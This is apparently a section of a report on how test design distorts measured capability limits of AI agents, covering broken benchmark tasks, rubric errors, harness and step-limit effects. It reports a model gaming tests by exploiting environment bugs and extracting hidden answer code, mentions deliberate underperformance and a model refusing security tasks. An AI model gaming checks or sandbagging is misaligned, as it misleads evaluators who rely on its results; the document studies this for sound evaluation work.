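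Liu and colleagues report that strong agents could sometimes order information and reject false assumptions, but had more trouble with long chains and with combining sources. A developer can learn more from this profile than from an average score. However, the theory describes the structure of the questions, and only results from many agents could show whether the four skills vary separately.

### Whether separate scores predict joint performance

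Analysing a market means identifying the relevant companies and then collecting the same figures for each. An agent that does both parts well in isolation may still lose track when it has to do them together, so its separate scores could be a poor guide to real work. Anyone choosing an agent for one kind of task therefore has good reason to test the exact combination of depth and breadth that the task requires.

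However, evaluators can measure the difficulty of doing both at once, as the interaction in a grid or as the shortfall in a supplied-target test. If it is small, the separate scores are enough to predict joint performance; otherwise, the evaluator can include it in the prediction. A joint score at level 5 can't support a prediction for any other combination, because agents X, Y and Z all score 50% there.

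WebSwarm's experiments suggest that separate scores for depth and breadth can predict performance on tasks that combine them fairly well. Song and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on deep questions, WideSearch and DeepWideSearch. Cell-level scores on DeepWideSearch correlated at 0.91 with accuracy on the deep questions and at 0.95 with cell-level scores on WideSearch. Without the weakest model, the correlations fall to 0.70 and 0.81. The correlation with WideSearch is probably inflated, because DeepWideSearch reuses many of WideSearch's tables.

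The same experiments also show why a developer would want the separate scores. WebSwarm normally chooses between several ways of organising a search. Song and colleagues tested versions that had to use either the deep or the wide method whenever an agent delegated work:

| Change in score, in points | Deep questions | WideSearch cells | DeepWideSearch cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep method only | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.9 |
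| Wide method only | −5.0 | −2.4 | −2.5 |

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the deep-only version lost points mainly on breadth and the wide-only version mainly on depth, although both scored lower on the joint tasks.

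## Apparent limits caused by the test

Even when an evaluator tests depth and breadth separately, the test itself can cause a failure. The task may be broken or the grader wrong, and the harness or scoring rule can cause a capable agent to fail. These errors matter more in an adaptive test than in a fixed one, because the controller searches for failures and bases its result on them.

### Broken tasks among the failures

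Suppose 5% of tasks are broken in a way that makes every agent fail, for example because the answer key is wrong. In 1,000 tasks, an agent that solves 70% of the sound ones fails 285 of those and all 50 broken ones, so broken tasks make up 15% of its failures. The share grows as agents improve:

| Success rate on sound tasks | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share of failures from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|
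| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 70% | 335 | 15% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

The share of failures caused by broken tasks also changes with the level within a single adaptive test. An agent with an ability of 5 solves about 95% of sound tasks at level 2, so about half of its failures there come from broken tasks. At level 5, its boundary, only about one in ten does. Failures at surprisingly easy levels are therefore the most worth checking, and in a climbing test such a failure also ends the test.

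If 5% of tasks at every level are broken, this agent's average result from one climb starting at level 1 falls from 3.7 to 3.3. A one-up-one-down staircase recovers from a broken task as it does from an unlucky failure, and settles only about 0.1 levels too low. The error is larger for stricter staircases. One that targets a 90% success rate settles 0.7 levels too low, and one that targets 95% has no level at which to settle, because only an agent that never failed a sound task could reach that rate.

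Filtering out easy tasks before a test raises the share of tasks that are broken. If 5% of tasks are broken and the evaluator drops the half of the sound tasks that a filter model solves, the broken share rises to 9.5%. Broken tasks then account for 26% of the failures of an agent that solves 70% of the remaining sound tasks.

OpenAI found a much higher share of flawed problems when it examined failures on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. Each problem asks an agent to fix a reported fault in a public software project, and hidden tests check the fix. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select these 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers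 reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them (82 problems).

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes. One set of tests requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

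The 59.4% share of flawed problems doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the set would be flawed, and this selection would have more than tripled the share. An agent that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would then score 83.6%. The best score was 80.9%, close to this limit of the test, when progress on the benchmark had slowed in a way that looked like a limit of the models.

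OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, too.

### Errors in grading

DR-Arena's examiner is supposed to grade against the rubric, but Gao and colleagues describe a match in which it relied on its memory instead. The question was about a 2005 contest held by the video-game website GameFAQs. The rubric correctly gave *Final Fantasy VII* as the winner, and so did agent A. Agent B named *Ocarina of Time*, which won a different contest in 2009. The examiner wrongly gave *Ocarina of Time* as the 2005 winner, wrongly stated that both agents had given that answer, and awarded the round to B.

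In another match, the rubric listed the wrong runner-up for a 2007 contest between game characters. The examiner used the correct one from memory and gave the win to GPT-5.1, the only agent that had named it. If the examiner had to follow the rubric, the verdict in the first match would have been right, but GPT-5.1 might not have won the second. A better rule would be for the examiner to flag any disagreement with the rubric and look up the fact before grading.

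A wrong verdict in an adaptive test also affects the next task. If two agents give the same correct answer but the rubric is wrong, DR-Arena can record a tie between two poor answers and lower both depth and breadth, as if the question had been too hard.

The human audit of DR-Arena found 89.1% of rubrics factually correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that a match includes at least one faulty rubric is 21% after two rounds and 44% after five. Not every faulty rubric changes the verdict, but long matches tend to be between agents of similar ability, where one wrong verdict can easily decide the winner. The errors may not be independent, because all the questions in a match come from the same tree and one outdated page can make several rubrics wrong. In that case, faulty rubrics would affect fewer matches but do more damage in each.

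Rubric errors can also create a false limit in breadth. Suppose each entry in a rubric has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others. A rubric with six entries is then fully correct 89% of the time, and one with 20 entries 67% of the time. At 34 entries, about half the rubrics contain an error. If a pass requires matching every entry, an agent that never makes a mistake will fail about half of the 34-entry tasks and appear to have reached its capability boundary.

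### The same model in two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts agents in unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Testing with the higher-scoring harness cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

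The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the model carries forward notes it has chosen to keep when it runs in the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes the Standard harness as provider-neutral and the Provider Adapter as specific to OpenAI.

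The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

In one ARC-AGI-3 game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved all six levels in a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. An evaluator using only the official harness would put the model's limit at level 1, while one using OpenAI's would find no limit in that game. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support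 the same conclusion.

Both of Astra's scores are useful. The Standard harness tests models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what Astra can do with software designed around it. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. As TNW points out, many reports (including its own) set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

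If the harness in a research test loses the agent's earlier findings, performance will probably suffer most on long chains of reasoning. The evaluator could easily mistake this for a limit on how deeply the agent can reason.

### Running out of steps or time

A limit on steps can produce a capability boundary even for an agent that never makes a mistake. Suppose such an agent needs three steps for each link in a chain of reasoning and four steps for each item it has to collect:

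| Step limit | Greatest depth, with a breadth of 1 | Greatest breadth, with a depth of 1 | Highest level when both rise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 60 | 18 | 14 | 8 |
| 120 | 38 | 29 | 17 |

With joint escalation and a limit of 30 steps, the agent passes every task up to level 4 and fails every task from level 5 on. If the evaluator doubles the limit, the apparent boundary also doubles, although the agent is no better at reasoning or collecting facts. Joint escalation reaches the step limit sooner than raising depth or breadth alone, because added depth and added breadth both use steps.

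Time limits have a similar effect, but they also make the result depend on how fast the model runs. TNW reports that on the ARC-AGI-3 games Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times as fast. With a tight time limit, an agent could finish in one harness but not in the other.

The recorded cause of a failure may not show that the budget was too small. In EvoProbe's first round, each run was limited to 30 steps. Guo and colleagues report that the judge models attributed 96.2% of 183 failures to errors in planning, reasoning or carrying out an attack, which leaves at most 3.8% for all other causes, including exhausted resources. However, the judges had to choose the earliest underlying cause. If an agent took a wrong turn and then ran out of steps, they would probably record a planning error, even if the agent would have recovered with more steps. The most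 reliable way to check whether the budget was too small is to run the task again with a larger one.

### Refusals and cheating

Guo and colleagues left GPT-5.6 Sol out of their experiments because it frequently refused the security tasks in trial runs. If they had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have measured the model's willingness to attempt the tasks as well as its skill. In a test that gets harder as the agent succeeds, such a model might stop at the first task that looks dangerous, even if the task is easy. An agent that underperforms on purpose would also end the test early.

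Cheating can push the result in the other direction. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, so it is a capability boundary on a scale of human working time. The model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

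| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The longer ones are especially doubtful because only five of the 228 tasks in the test are designed to take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, METR believes the model is not far ahead of the best existing ones on software and research tasks.

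Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who needs the work done within the rules, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts where the model cheated is fair only if the model is no more likely to cheat on tasks it can't solve than on tasks it can. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes ones that would mostly have failed and makes the result too high.

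A fixed test lets the evaluator score the same runs under all three rules, as METR did. In an adaptive test, the controller has to choose a rule during the test. If the agent cheats at level 6, a staircase moves to level 7 or level 5 depending on whether the rule counts the attempt as a pass or a failure, and the evaluator can't recover the tasks the agent would have faced under the other rule. The best response is to close the loophole and repeat the same task. Replacing it with a different task would introduce the same bias as discarding the attempt.

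METR believes that the harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who word their rules differently may find different limits.

### Checking the failures that set the limit

Adaptive tests make it easier to check whether the test itself caused the failures, because the result depends heavily on a few failures near the reported limit. An evaluator who runs one short staircase may have only five or six failures to examine, whereas OpenAI's audit required at least 828 individual reviews for 138 problems.

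The simplest check is to repeat the failed task. If the agent passes most of the repeats, the first failure was probably bad luck. Repeated failures are harder to interpret. Suppose again that 5% of tasks are broken, and that the agent has a 70% chance of passing each attempt at any sound task. The chance that the task is broken rises from 15% after one failure to 37% after two and 66% after three. In practice, some sound tasks are too hard for the agent to ever pass, and more repeats can't distinguish these from broken ones. The repeats should be used only to diagnose the failure, because counting the task as passed if any repeat succeeds would raise the reported limit.

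Another check is to write new tasks that keep the suspected cause of the failure and change everything else. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a system that does this automatically:

1. A language model reads the failed run and proposes an explanation, including the mistake, the condition that triggered it and how to correct it.
2. The system writes new tasks, called siblings, that keep the triggering condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format.
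3. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether it makes the same mistake.
4. If the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings tested, the system attributes it to the agent's general behaviour. If it recurs in none, the system calls it task-specific.

For example, an agent might analyse a data file and calculate the right total but never save the required report. A sibling task might replace the file analysis with a database query but still require a saved report.

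Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations, 94 of them on at least three siblings. For 48 of those 94, the mistake recurred in no sibling. For 26, it recurred in some siblings but too few to count as general behaviour, and for only 20, it recurred often enough. A plausible explanation of a single failure is therefore weak evidence of what an agent can't do. The original tasks behind the 48 failed explanations may still have been sound, because the explanations may have been wrong or the siblings may have been easier in some way the system missed. Language models proposed the explanations, wrote the siblings and judged the results, so they could have made related errors.

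The same method could test why the agent failed in the tower example, where the date of the Statue of Liberty probably misled it at depth three. One group of new questions would have a depth of three and no misleading date, and another would have a depth of two and a misleading date. If the agent failed only the questions with a misleading date, the evaluator should not report a limit in depth.

A recurring failure may still come from an impossible task, so the evaluator should confirm that another solver can succeed. However, that solver may succeed by using information the task does not provide. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required a new setting that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it knew about this setting from the software's release notes, which it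 had probably seen in training. A success is evidence that a task is sound only if the solver worked from information given in the task or available through the permitted tools, so someone has to read the run to check.

The evaluator should then vary the budget and, if possible, the harness. If an agent fails at depth 5 and breadth 5 with 30 steps but passes with 60, the step limit caused the failure. This check may be worthwhile even though Huang and colleagues classified only 3.1% of 940 failures as harness-related, because classifying a failure doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded in a different harness. For example, someone reading Astra's failed games in the Standard harness could reasonably have blamed its reasoning.

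Checking only the failures would make the result too high, because some passes are also wrong. When Huang and colleagues reviewed newly generated tasks, the most common defect was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. It appeared in 565 of 1,451 attempts to build a task. In 323 attempts, some of which may be among those 565, the grader did not check the requested outcome. The evaluator should therefore review a sample of passes near the boundary as carefully as the failures.

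Finally, the report should state the settings at which the agent stopped advancing and how it failed there. "Reached level 4" could mean that the agent gave wrong answers at level 5, ran out of steps, or refused the task. "Failed five of six tasks at depth 5 and breadth 5, four of them by reaching the 30-step limit" shows that the next test should use a higher step limit.
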